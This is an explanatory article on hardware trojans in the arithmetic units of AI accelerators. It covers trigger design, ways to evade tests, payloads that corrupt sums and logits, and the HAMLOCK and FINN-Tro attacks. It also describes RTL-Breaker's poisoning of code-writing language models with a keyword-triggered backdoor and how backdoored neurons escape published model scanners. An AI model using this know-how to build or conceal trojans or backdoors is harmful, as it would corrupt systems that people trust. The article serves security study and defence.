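# Hardware Trojans in the Arithmetic Units of Neural Network Accelerators

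## What do an accelerator's arithmetic units compute, and what is a trojan in them?

A hardware trojan is a malicious addition or change that someone secretly makes to a chip's circuitry during its design or manufacture. Security researchers first studied trojans in ordinary processors and encryption chips, and later in neural network accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. These accelerators can be graphics processors (GPUs), purpose-built chips such as Google's Tensor Processing Units, or designs loaded onto FPGAs, which are chips with rewirable logic.

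A trojan in an accelerator can be in the memory, the control logic or the datapath (the circuits that operands and results flow through). Every model output passes through the datapath, which consists mostly of multipliers and adders, with some smaller units for functions such as exponentials.

### One layer, worked by hand

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights (the numbers set by training), usually adds an offset, and applies a nonlinear function f to each result. This can be written as Y = f(XW + b), where each row of X is one input. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix product, plus any offset. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. The last layer produces logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each class or possible next word before choosing one.

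Suppose X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), W has rows (5, −6) and (7, 4), and the offset is zero. The first entry of the product XW is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the full product has rows (19, 2) and (43, −2). ReLU, the simplest common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layer's output has rows (19, 2) and (43, 0).

A multiply-accumulate unit, or MAC, does this work by multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. A single MAC would need eight steps for the example. A systolic array spreads these steps over a grid of processing elements. Each element holds a MAC and a few registers, and passes data to its neighbours at each clock tick. In the array below, each element keeps one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while partial sums move down. The second number of each input enters the bottom row one tick late so that it meets the correct partial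 sum.

| Tick | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight −6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×(−6) = −6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×(−6) = −18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | −6 + 2×4 = **2** |
| 4 | | | | −18 + 4×4 = **−2** |

The four bold numbers leave the array at the bottom. After the weights were loaded, no cell had to fetch one from memory again. This is the appeal of the design, because fetching a number uses far more energy than multiplying it. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit had a grid of 256 by 256 cells.

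Engineers call this arrangement weight-stationary. In an output-stationary array, each cell instead keeps the running sum for one entry of the product while inputs and weights both stream past. The choice affects which results a tampered cell could corrupt. In the table, both 19 and 43 pass through the bottom-left cell, so a fault there can affect the whole first column of the result. In an output-stationary array, the cell that computes 43 would do the whole sum itself and never handle 19. Real matrices are much larger than the grid, so either kind of array processes them in tiles and uses each cell repeatedly.

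Some accelerators form many products at once and sum them in an adder tree instead of passing sums from cell to cell. The tree adds the products in pairs, level by level, so eight products need four adders at the first level, two at the second and one at the third. A tensor core is a unit in a GPU that multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third. Nvidia's first version, from 2017, worked on 4-by-4 matrices. The term "tensor core" refers to this function and doesn't specify the wiring, so a tensor core may well contain adder trees.

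Designs also differ in how many layers share the same circuits. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) contrasts systolic designs, which reuse their processing units for successive layers, with "dataflow" designs on FPGAs, which give each layer its own hardware. ("Dataflow" has a different meaning in "weight-stationary dataflow".) In a design with one block per layer, an attacker who wants to alter only the logits can easily target the final layer's block. In a shared array, the trojan also needs a way to detect which layer is being computed.

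### Number formats

Accelerators use short numbers because multipliers for them take less area and energy. The simplest format is int8, which holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. The largest product of two such numbers is 16,384, which is too big for eight bits, so the MAC adds its products into a 32-bit accumulator. The accumulator can hold the sum of about 131,000 products of that size. The hardware then rescales the sum and rounds it back to eight bits for the next layer.

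Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. A sign bit gives plus or minus, the mantissa gives the digits, and the exponent gives the power of two that scales them.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit float, E5M2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
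| 8-bit float, E4M3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |

Bfloat16 has the same range as a 32-bit float but less precision. The two 8-bit floating-point formats balance range and precision differently, and hardware normally sums their products in a wider format.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position and the number format. In bfloat16, flipping the lowest mantissa bit of the weight 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, a difference too small to noticeably affect any network. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In int8, a single flipped bit can change a number by at most 128, but a flip high in the 32-bit accumulator can change the sum by more than a billion.

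### Nonlinearity units

ReLU needs almost no hardware because the circuit only checks the sign bit and outputs either the number or zero. Other functions have no such shortcut, so designers approximate them. For an 8-bit input, a lookup table with 256 stored answers is enough. For longer inputs, a common method divides the curve into pieces and replaces each piece with a straight line, which takes one multiplication and one addition to evaluate. The sigmoid function, for example, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Between inputs of 0 and 1, a line from 0.5 to 0.731 can approximate it. At an input of 0.5, the line gives 0.616, while the true value is 0.622. Because the design includes small errors like this, a checker cannot simply require the exact mathematical answer.

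Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. It subtracts the largest score from all of them, takes the exponential of each result, and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Hardware can compute e^x by rewriting it as a power of two and splitting the new exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For x = −1, the new exponent is −1.443, or −2 plus 0.557. The whole number goes into the exponent bits of the result, and only the fraction needs a table or a short polynomial.

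Normalization layers keep activations in a steady range by dividing them by a measure of their spread, which requires computing a reciprocal square root. A typical circuit looks up a rough guess y for 1/√a and improves it by replacing y with y(3 − ay²)/2. For a = 4, a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472 and then 0.498, close to the true value of 0.5. Because each reciprocal square root multiplies a whole row of activations, one wrong result affects more values than one wrong product does.

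*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that dedicated circuits for these functions finish in a fixed number of clock cycles. This makes it harder for outsiders to learn secrets by timing the chip.

### Trigger and payload

Lee and colleagues define hardware trojans as circuits that cause malicious effects without the original designer's knowledge. A trojan generally has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the trojan, typically on an event too rare to occur during testing. The payload changes the computation; in other parts of a chip, a payload might instead leak data or drain a battery. A few published trojans have no trigger and run all the time, but they escape notice because their payload affects only certain input images.

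Ahmed and colleagues built a trojan with both a trigger and a payload. They started from FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into a circuit for an FPGA, and altered the block that computes the last layer. The trigger counts inferences (runs of the network). In periodic mode it fires on every Nth run, and in persistent mode it fires on run N and stays on. The payload leaves the weights unchanged but adds a large number to one class's logit, subtracts a large number from it, or swaps the logits of two classes.

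With N set to 5, the persistent version that boosts one class lowered accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 84.19% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Both tasks have ten classes, so a network that always gives the same answer scores about 10%.

FINN's own checks missed the trojan because they simulate one input and then reset the design, so the counter never reaches 5. Running a thousand test images on the finished board would have exposed this version at once. Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a larger N or a less disruptive payload, but their measurements at these settings show a gap in one tool's checks and give little evidence of how long a trojan could go undetected in use.

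Trojans can also be very small. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that added 62 lookup tables, the basic logic cells of an FPGA, to a design that had 44,704.

### Where a trojan can enter

Few companies make every part of a chip themselves. Most license ready-made design blocks, such as a floating-point multiplier or a memory controller. The supplier of a block knows it completely and can change anything in it, but usually doesn't know which chip will use it or what networks that chip will run. Physical components now carry the same risk. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) review systems that combine chiplets, small dies from different vendors, in one package, and warn that any of those dies may come from an untrusted design house or foundry.

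An attacker can also corrupt the tool that writes the design. In the FINN case, Ahmed and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify the compiler but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker still knows where the logits will appear, because the compiler places the last layer. Attackers can also target language models that write hardware code. Knechtel and colleagues describe one such attack, RTL-Breaker, which plants poisoned examples in public code collections. A model fine-tuned on these examples writes normal circuits until a rare keyword appears in a request, then writes a syntactically valid trojan without the engineer's knowledge. One published defence lowered the attack's success rate to 33%, and another brought it close to zero.

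The next stage is the RTL, the description of the chip in a hardware language. An insider here can understand the design better than any other attacker, because they have readable names, the specification and often the test suite. They can change any function by adding a few lines, but colleagues read the same code. Creating a trojan may also take less skill than it used to. According to NYU's *Caution* (2026), a study led by Jason Blocklove, a doctoral student at New York University, found that AI systems such as ChatGPT can create hardware trojans that escape detection.

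Software then turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and wires that implement it. An attacker at this stage, perhaps a contractor or the author of the software, has to identify the multiplier before rewiring it, because the purpose of the gates is no longer spelled out. The design house can also compare the netlist with trusted RTL afterwards using equivalence checking, a mathematical proof that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. This should reveal a changed function.

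The layout specifies where each gate and wire lies on the silicon. An attacker who has the layout can add gates in the gaps and connect them to nearby wires, as far as free space and signal timing allow.

The foundry comes last and receives the layout without the RTL. Its engineers can work out the gates from the shapes in the layout, and they can add transistors or alter the electrical properties of existing ones. They can also make these changes on only some wafers. Checking the design files will not catch them. Knechtel and colleagues describe a partial remedy called split manufacturing, in which a trusted factory makes the layer that connects the chiplets, so that the chiplet foundries never see the full netlist. This probably protects arithmetic units less than other parts, because a block of identical cells repeated thousands of times is easy to recognise in any layout.

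At nearly all of these stages, the attacker does not have the network that the accelerator will run. An encryption chip runs a published cipher, so anyone can work out in advance what a changed bit will do. Neural networks, as Lee and colleagues stress, vary in structure and number format, and they usually tolerate small random errors. An attacker who tampers with a general-purpose accelerator must therefore choose a payload that does harm in almost any model, or arrange for someone to control the trojan later through the inputs.

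### Bugs, defects, faults and tampered weights

Design bugs can also make an accelerator compute wrongly or leave it open to attack, and in the design files only intent separates a bug from a trojan. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module that receives configuration commands never checks who sent them. Of 31 test requests, 30 reached internal units and the other went to an unused address. The paper does not claim that real products are exploitable, since the surrounding chip may filter such requests. Nothing suggests the flaw was malicious, but a careful attacker would want a trojan to look like this kind of oversight.

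A manufacturing defect is unintentional and typically affects individual chips. If it produces wrong results without raising an error signal, engineers call this silent data corruption.

An attacker can also cause errors in an unmodified chip while it runs, for instance by disrupting its clock or power supply. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles noticeably degraded a network's accuracy, even though the attackers knew nothing about the model. The circuit stays intact, and the errors stop when the interference stops.

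News reports most easily confuse trojans with tampered weights. Gururaj Saileshwar and two students at the University of Toronto built an attack called GPUHammer, which accesses memory rapidly until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring regions. In a test on an Nvidia RTX A6000, they flipped one exponent bit of a weight (University of Toronto, *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*), and the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*). The accuracy fell because a flip in the exponent changes a weight exponentially (iTnews, *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*), as in the bfloat16 example above, although this test used another 16-bit format.

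Reloading the weights from a clean copy undoes this damage, and checking a cryptographic hash of the weights would reveal it. Neither step helps against a trojan in a multiplier, because the multiplier then produces wrong products from correct weights.

The categories overlap in one case, when a trojan alters weights on their way into the chip. Ahmed and colleagues cite an example in which Warnecke and colleagues put a trojan into the circuit that loads parameters into an AMD Xilinx accelerator. This trojan is in the memory path and does not change the arithmetic units.

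### The public record

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly reported a trojan in the arithmetic units of a commercial AI chip. The published examples are laboratory demonstrations, many of them on FPGAs.

Recent headlines are about hardware security problems other than trojans in arithmetic units. On November 30, 2026, Osborne listed memory attacks on GPUs, firmware bypasses in servers and counterfeit chips. A month earlier, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) covered what appears to be a demonstration by the security company Eclypsium. According to a Taiwanese report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers remotely altered a model's weights on Nvidia hardware, and the model then advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The arithmetic circuits still worked as designed. Nvidia replied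 that strong memory protections block this kind of attack.

Governments have also suspected chip makers of hiding functions in their own chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026) reported in November 2026 that, according to a US congressman, Nvidia representatives had privately admitted the company can track where its AI chips are. Even if he is right, such tracking falls outside Lee and colleagues' definition, because the designer would know about it and it does not change what the chip computes.

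Outside AI, people tamper with hardware on its way to customers. Zetter (2026) reported in October, in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*, that the hardware hacker Joe Grand says he found implants in two Trezor devices, which store cryptocurrency keys. Similar implants had already turned up in devices from Trezor's competitor Ledger. Trezor says it has no evidence of any compromise.

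The empty record for AI chips is weak evidence that they are clean, because few people are in a position to look. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, found that security research has concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to Google's Tensor Processing Units or to newer chips built for language models. They also found no standard platform for checking the security of any of them. Opening chips to look for tampering is itself still a research topic, one that a team at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy is pursuing, according to Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?*

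## How does a trojan in an arithmetic unit know when to act?

A trigger has to stay off during every test the chip's owner might run and turn on when the attacker wants it to. *Combinational* triggers depend only on the signals present at that moment, such as two particular wires both carrying a 1. *Sequential* triggers also have memory, such as a counter, so they can respond to earlier events. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) uses this division and notes that most stealthy trojans rely on rare signal values, rare inputs or long chains of events.

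Most signals inside an arithmetic unit are numbers (operands, products and running sums), so the obvious trigger is a number that rarely occurs.

### One wrong product

The idea of hiding a trigger in a multiplier comes from cryptography. *Bug Attacks* (Biham, Carmeli and Shamir, 2008) considers a popular processor that multiplies every pair of words correctly except one pair, a and b. The Pentium division bug of the mid-1990s was an accidental precedent. It gave slightly inaccurate results for extremely rare inputs, which was a nuisance for most people. Biham and colleagues showed that a similarly rare multiplication bug would be a disaster for users of the RSA cipher.

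RSA relies on a public number n, the product of two secret primes, p and q, where p is the smaller. To save time, many programs decrypt a message C by working separately with its remainders modulo p and modulo q, then combining the two results.

1. The attacker picks a C close to √n, so that it lies between p and q, and writes a and b into its lowest words.
2. Reducing C modulo p scrambles it, so a and b almost certainly vanish from that half of the calculation.
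3. Reducing C modulo q changes nothing, because C is smaller than q. The processor then squares C, which includes multiplying a by b, and gets a wrong result.
4. The decrypted message is now correct modulo p and wrong modulo q. The attacker raises it to the public exponent and subtracts C. The result is divisible by p but not by q, so its greatest common divisor with n is p.

One message is enough to break the key, even if the product of the 32-bit words a and b is wrong in just one low-order bit. Other users would hardly ever trigger the bug, because a random 1,024-bit number contains a given 32-bit word with a probability of about 2⁻²⁷ and contains both words with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁴. In 2012, other researchers carried out the same kind of attack in software, using a rare bug in the OpenSSL library to recover a server's private key.

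A neural network is a harder target for this attack. One wrong bit makes an RSA result completely wrong but usually has little effect on a network's output, so the payload has to be larger. RSA also passes the attacker's digits straight to the multiplier, while a network passes its input to the multiplier only in the first layer, usually after software has rescaled it. From the second layer on, the operands depend on sums over many inputs, and an attacker can't choose them exactly without knowing the weights.

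### How rare is a match?

If every operand bit pattern were equally likely and a multiplier performed a billion operations per second, a trigger that compares k bits would fire on average every 2ᵏ ÷ 10⁹ seconds.

| Bits compared | Example | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | One pair of 8-bit operands | 66 microseconds |
| 32 | One pair of 16-bit operands | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 | Three 16-bit operands | 3.3 days |
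| 64 | Two successive pairs of 16-bit operands | 585 years |

As the first row shows, a single operand pair is too common to be a good trigger in an int8 multiplier. There are only 65,536 possible pairs, and each would come up about 15,000 times a second. A trigger in such a unit would have to include the running sum or several consecutive operands. Biham and colleagues had far more pairs to choose from, since a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸.

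The 585-year wait for an accidental firing in the last row is for one multiplier. If a foundry put the same trojan into all 65,536 cells of a 256-by-256 array, the wait would fall to 3.3 days. A million chips with one tampered cell each would together produce a false firing about every five hours. The attacker can lengthen the wait by comparing more bits, but this requires a bigger circuit.

### Real operands are not uniform

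A trigger pattern's length is a poor guide to how often it will occur in real data. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trojan, by Ye and colleagues, that checks 72 bits of the input image, the colour values of a 3-by-3 patch of pixels. If pixel values were uniformly random and the trojan checked a billion patches per second, a particular patch would appear about once every 150,000 years. But if the attacker picked pure white, any photograph with an overexposed sky could set it off.

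Operands inside the network are just as unevenly distributed. ReLU produces many exact zeros, and compilers add more when they pad a matrix to fit the array. The other values tend to cluster. If they followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, four of the 256 exponent codes in bfloat16 would cover about 85% of them. The value 1.25 would appear about once in 700 operands, compared with once in 65,536 under the uniform assumption. If both operands followed this curve, the pair (1.25, 1.25) would occur about 2,000 times a second instead of once every 4.3 seconds.

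At the other extreme, an operand near 10³⁰ would practically never occur in a working network. A trigger set to this value would be very unlikely to fire during tests, but the attacker would need a way to produce such a number inside someone else's model.

Matches also come in bursts because a cell in a weight-stationary array keeps one weight for many clock cycles. If that weight matches its half of the trigger pattern, uniformly random 16-bit inputs would complete the match about every 66 microseconds until the array loads the next weight. The trojan can't fire while the cell holds any other weight. It might therefore fire on every request to one customer's model and never on another's.

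In *FeSHI*, Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021) used the bell curve of a layer's output values to choose a rare trigger. In their scenario, a company spreads an image classifier over several FPGAs and hires outside firms to build the middle layers. A malicious firm never gets the images or the first and last layers, but it gets sample inputs and outputs to check its own work. It uses these to plot a layer's output values and picks a trigger range more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the first layer of LeNet, a small network for reading digits, this meant values above about 450 or below about −441. A hundred sample images were enough to estimate these limits to within 4%.

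How often the trojan fires depends heavily on whether the trigger monitors all 3,456 values that this layer produces for an image, only the 576 in one channel, or a single value. On a true bell curve, 0.27% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values were independent and the trigger accepted all of these outliers, monitoring all 3,456 values would give about nine hits per image, so the trojan would fire on almost every image. It would fire on 79% of images if the trigger monitored one channel, and on one image in 370 if it monitored a single value.

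To avoid this, Odetola and colleagues accept only a slice of the tail and test how often values fall within it, aiming for the trojan to fire on at most 10% of images. Even at 10%, thirty test images would have a 96% chance of including at least one that sets off the trojan, though the tester would also need a trusted model to compare the outputs with. Another version stores five ranges and uses a value from each input image to pick one, which makes it harder to prepare a test input for any particular range.

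### Slow paths

Ghandali, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans*, worked out how to build the kind of multiplier that Biham and colleagues had imagined, without adding any gates. A multiplier must finish its work within one clock tick. The time it needs depends on the operands, because each new operand sets off chains of switching gates, and only certain operands set off the longest chains. The attacker slightly slows some transistors along one rarely used chain. The product then arrives too late, and the chip stores a wrong result, only when an operand uses that chain.

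They tried this on a simulated 32-bit multiplier whose slowest path normally took 2,520 picoseconds. A search program first picked a path that few operands use. To check the choice, they increased the path's delay to twice the normal maximum, and 4 of 10,000 random inputs gave errors, compared with 174 for the best of 750 randomly chosen paths. A second program then spread a smaller delay over the path's gates to disturb other paths as little as possible. Over 240 hours of computing, they simulated 260 million random inputs and found none that took longer than 2,520 picoseconds, although the input they had prepared as the trigger did.

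More delay makes the errors more frequent, so the attacker can tune the rate. In one setting, about one multiplication in 17 million went wrong, which would be about 21 errors a second at that setting's clock speed. Ghandali and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure error rates between roughly 2⁻²⁶ and 2⁻⁹⁸, so an attacker in this range would be unsure how often the trojan fires by accident. Heat and low supply voltage also slow transistors, so the rate on a real chip would probably drift.

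Whether the trojan triggers also depends on the previous multiplication, because each multiplication starts from the electrical state that the last one left behind. Ghandali and colleagues held a triggering pair of operands fixed and put random operands before it. The multiplication failed in 892 of 10,000 trials. When the preceding pair had the same second operand as the triggering pair, it failed in 1,813. A weight-stationary array constantly meets this second condition, since it holds one operand fixed from one clock cycle to the next.

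This work targeted cryptographic chips, as did the follow-up by Ito, Ueno and colleagues (2018), *A Non-Reversible Insertion Method for Hardware Trojans*. The small multipliers in AI chips have fewer input sequences in which to hide a trigger. Two successive pairs of operands have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations in a 32-bit multiplier but only about 4.3 billion in an 8-bit one, so a tester who could feed the 8-bit multiplier directly could try them all in a few seconds.

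The accumulator behind the multiplier is wider, but its slow cases can still be common. Chips write −5 as a long row of ones ending in 011. Adding 8 creates a carry that must pass through 28 positions to give 3. With uniform operands, each position passes a carry on with a probability of one half, so a run of 28 has a chance of about one in 270 million. In a real network, a similarly long carry occurs whenever a small running sum crosses from negative to positive. An attacker who slowed this path because long carries were rare in tests with random operands would get a trojan that fires all the time.

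Wear can also serve as a trigger. An attacker can rewire an adder's inputs so that some of its transistors age faster, and the adder becomes too slow to finish within a clock cycle only after years of use.

### Sequences and counters

A trojan with a little memory can build a rare trigger from a short pattern. Two matches of a 32-bit pattern on successive clock cycles would occur by chance once in 585 years. If the circuit accepted the second match at any later time, the average wait would be only 8.6 seconds.

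The trojan in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* is triggered by a sequence. Neurons in a spiking network exchange timed pulses instead of numbers, and the trojan activates when one particular neuron alternates between pulse and silence for ten steps. A neuron that pulsed at random would match this pattern once in 1,024 tries. The pattern never appeared when the researchers ran all 1,341 available samples, because this neuron doesn't pulse at random, though with that many samples the true rate could still be as high as about one in 450. The attacker activates the trojan with a specially computed input lasting 15 milliseconds.

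Counters don't depend on the data, so unevenly distributed operands don't affect them. Ahmed and colleagues built one that counts runs of the network, which requires a signal marking where each run begins or ends. A counter of clock ticks needs only the clock. At a billion ticks per second, a 32-bit counter fills up in 4.3 seconds and a 56-bit counter in 2.3 years.

An ordinary counter loses its count when the power is cut, though, so in a chip that restarts every month it would never reach 2.3 years. A counter also doesn't let the attacker choose whose input gets the wrong answer.

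### Which layer, and whose model?

An attacker may want to corrupt only the last layer, or only one company's model, but a trojan inside a single processing element has almost no information about which layer or model is running. Suppose a language model has 200 weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. An array of 256 by 256 processing elements handles each matrix in 256 tiles, and each element holds one weight from every tile in turn, or 51,200 weights in one pass through the model. The value of a weight doesn't identify its layer, since a value such as 0.013 can occur in both layer 3 and layer 30.

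The order isn't fixed either. The compiler, the software that turns a model into a schedule for the chip, chooses the tile size and the sequence of operations, and may merge several operations into one. The serving software may process requests from many users together. After an update to either program, the same weight could end up in a different cell at a different time.

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evil from Within* that accelerators are built before the models they will run and usually keep no record of the context in which they work.

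To act on chosen layers, the trojan would need extra signals, at minimum a pulse at the start of each inference and either a layer number or a running count of tiles. In the example above, tile 12,801 begins the 51st matrix, as long as the tile size and order stay the same. To target a particular neuron, the trojan would also need the current tile's position within the matrix. To target a particular model, it would need some way to recognise that model.

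The chip's control logic holds most of this information, except perhaps the identity of the model, because it has to fetch the right data at the right time. To use it, the attacker must run wires from the control logic to the tampered cell or tamper with the control logic as well. The memory bus is another possible source. A chip often writes one layer's output to memory and reads it back as the next layer's input, and Lee and colleagues report that outsiders have used this pattern to work out where layers start and end. A trojan connected to the bus could presumably do the same.

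Warnecke and colleagues got around the problem by postponing the choice of target. Their trojan, which sits in the circuit that loads weights, is inactive when the chip leaves the factory. Later the attacker gets hold of a device in use, extracts its model, works out which weights to replace, and programs a list of them into the trojan through a hidden interface. From then on, the trojan compares incoming data with its list and replaces the weights that match.

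In a test on a traffic-sign classifier, replacing 30 weights made the network read stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image. With other models, the trojan stays inactive. The attack requires a second break-in after the device has been sold, perhaps during a car's inspection or through a software update.

Chips built for one fixed network, with separate circuits for each layer as in the FINN designs, don't have this problem. These chips are mostly for phones, cars and other devices that need to save power. Data centres use programmable chips, where an attacker needs help from the compiler or the model.

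### HAMLOCK

In HAMLOCK, an attack by Amgain and colleagues, the trojan uses the model to detect when to act. A malicious hardware vendor edits the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a small patch of pixels appears in an image. The edited model still classifies such images correctly, but a trojan in the chip monitors those neurons and changes the final answer when their values jump. The hard part is recognising the patch in any possible image, and the trojan leaves this to the network, which does it well.

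In the simplest version there is one edited neuron, in the first layer, and it responds only to the pixels under the patch. The attacker adjusts its offset so that its value is negative for normal images and positive for patched ones. The hardware then has to read just one bit, the sign. (It must do so before ReLU, whose output is never negative.)

The three-neuron version uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers and reads the 8-bit exponents of their values. In a 32-bit float, any number from 8 up to 16 has the exponent code 130, so a circuit that checks for codes above 130 detects values of 16 or more without using the other bits. The trojan acts only if all three neurons pass their thresholds, because a single neuron deep in the network separates clean and patched images less reliably, and some clean images would cross one threshold by chance.

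Once the trigger fires, the payload adds a large bias to the logit of the attacker's chosen class. The published circuit adds the bias to the logit's exponent, which multiplies the logit by a power of two. This works if the logit is positive, but it would make a negative logit more negative.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets, using one or two network designs for each.

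| Dataset | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Largest loss of accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 points |

Without the tampered chip, the edited models classified at most 0.6% of the patched images as the attacker's class. The trojan did not change accuracy on clean images, so it must rarely have fired by mistake. The loss in the last column comes from the edited weights.

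The hardware can also combine triggers. In a small experiment with patches in two corners of the image, the trojan fired every time both patches were present and never when only one was. Amgain and colleagues suggest that a counter could also, for example, keep a car's trojan off until the car reaches a certain mileage.

They then tried a range of published defences against backdoored models:

- **Scanning the model.** Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer, and MNTD looks for statistical oddities. Neither flagged any of the edited models. They also missed an ordinary software backdoor called DFBA that served as a comparison.
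- **Scanning the inputs with access to the model.** IBD-PSC and TED did no better than chance against HAMLOCK, although they caught DFBA almost every time.
- **Scanning the inputs from outside.** STRIP and BBCaL use only inputs and outputs, so Amgain and colleagues could also run them with the trojan active. Results were mostly close to chance, but these two tools were weak against DFBA as well.
- **Retraining and pruning.** The one-neuron attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron attack in about 90% of cases or more. Retraining on patched images didn't help, because the model was already labelling them correctly.

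Most of these failures are less impressive than they sound. Except in the runs of STRIP and BBCaL with the trojan active, the defences examined a model that gives no wrong answers on its own, so they had no misbehaviour to find. The tests do show that checking the model separately from the chip isn't enough.

The attacker needs full access to the model's weights, permission or opportunity to edit them, and control over the chip's design or manufacture. A contractor who puts a customer's model onto a custom chip could plausibly have all three, but a company that makes general-purpose chips and never handles the model is much less likely to. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from their scope. For programmable accelerators, they propose placing trojans in a few processing elements and having a corrupted compiler send the edited neurons there. They expect this to take minimal effort, but their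 hardware estimates are for accelerators built around a single network.

They also ran no hardware detection tests. They argue that a tester could never try enough inputs to set off the trigger, and that normal manufacturing differences would hide the extra circuitry. The evidence for the second claim comes from design software estimates. The estimated increase in area was at most 0.1%, but the three-neuron trojan raised the smallest accelerator's estimated power use by 3.4%.

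All the published results are for image classifiers. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia says he expects the same activation monitoring to work for language models on FPGAs and custom chips, and that his team is developing such attacks.

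## What can malicious logic do inside a multiplier, adder tree or systolic array?

Multiplier arrays and adder trees compute sums of products, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each w is a weight and each x is an activation. Once a trojan in these circuits triggers, its payload corrupts some of the sums. The harm depends on how large the errors are, how many sums they affect and, in some attacks, what the attacker did to the model beforehand.

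### Errors in a single sum

The bottom-left cell of the 2-by-2 array in the earlier worked example holds the weight 7. Without a Trojan, it produces 5 + 7×2 = 19 for the first input and 15 + 7×4 = 43 for the second.

| Payload | Error in y | 19 becomes | 43 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the product | −wx | 5 | 15 |
| Flip the product's sign | −2wx | −9 | −13 |
| Flip a bit of the weight (here the bit worth 8) | ±8x | 35 | 75 |
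| Flip a bit of the running sum (here the bit worth 16) | ±16 | 3 | 59 |
| Add a constant (here 100) | +100 | 119 | 143 |
| Swap two results (here with the second column) | difference between the two | 2 | −2 |

The first three errors are proportional to the activation x, so they vanish when x is zero, which is common after a ReLU. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) uses this property to locate defective weight registers. An error e in one register changes the sum by e times x, so an engineer who feeds a different known number into each row can usually work out which row is faulty.

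A constant added to the running sum corrupts it whatever the activation is. For the same reason, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* that setting a defective cell's weight to zero doesn't always prevent errors. The sum still passes through the cell and can be corrupted there.

Dropping one product usually does little harm. If a layer adds 4,096 products of similar size and random sign, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 64 times as large as one product. Losing one product shifts the sum by about 1.6% of its typical size, and flipping its sign shifts it by about 3.1%.

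Zhang and colleagues found that the damage from a fault depends heavily on the type of error it causes. They simulated a 256-by-256 array gate by gate and fixed random internal signals at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect might. Four faulty MACs out of 65,536 cut a speech recognition network's accuracy from 74.13% to 39.69%, because the faults often hit high-order bits and produced huge sums. They then added a bypass that skips a faulty cell, so its product is left out of the sum. With a quarter of all cells bypassed, this network and one for reading digits lost almost no accuracy. AlexNet, a larger image classifier, lost accuracy with far fewer cells bypassed.

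These faults were random, but an attacker who knows the model can choose which products to corrupt, so even dropping a product can do harm. In *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) picked a few especially influential weights in each of several image classifiers. Setting these weights to zero reduced accuracy by 26.7% on average, and reversing their signs reduced it by 48.1%. Reversing a weight's sign causes twice as large an error in the sum as setting it to zero, though accuracy doesn't generally fall in proportion to the error.

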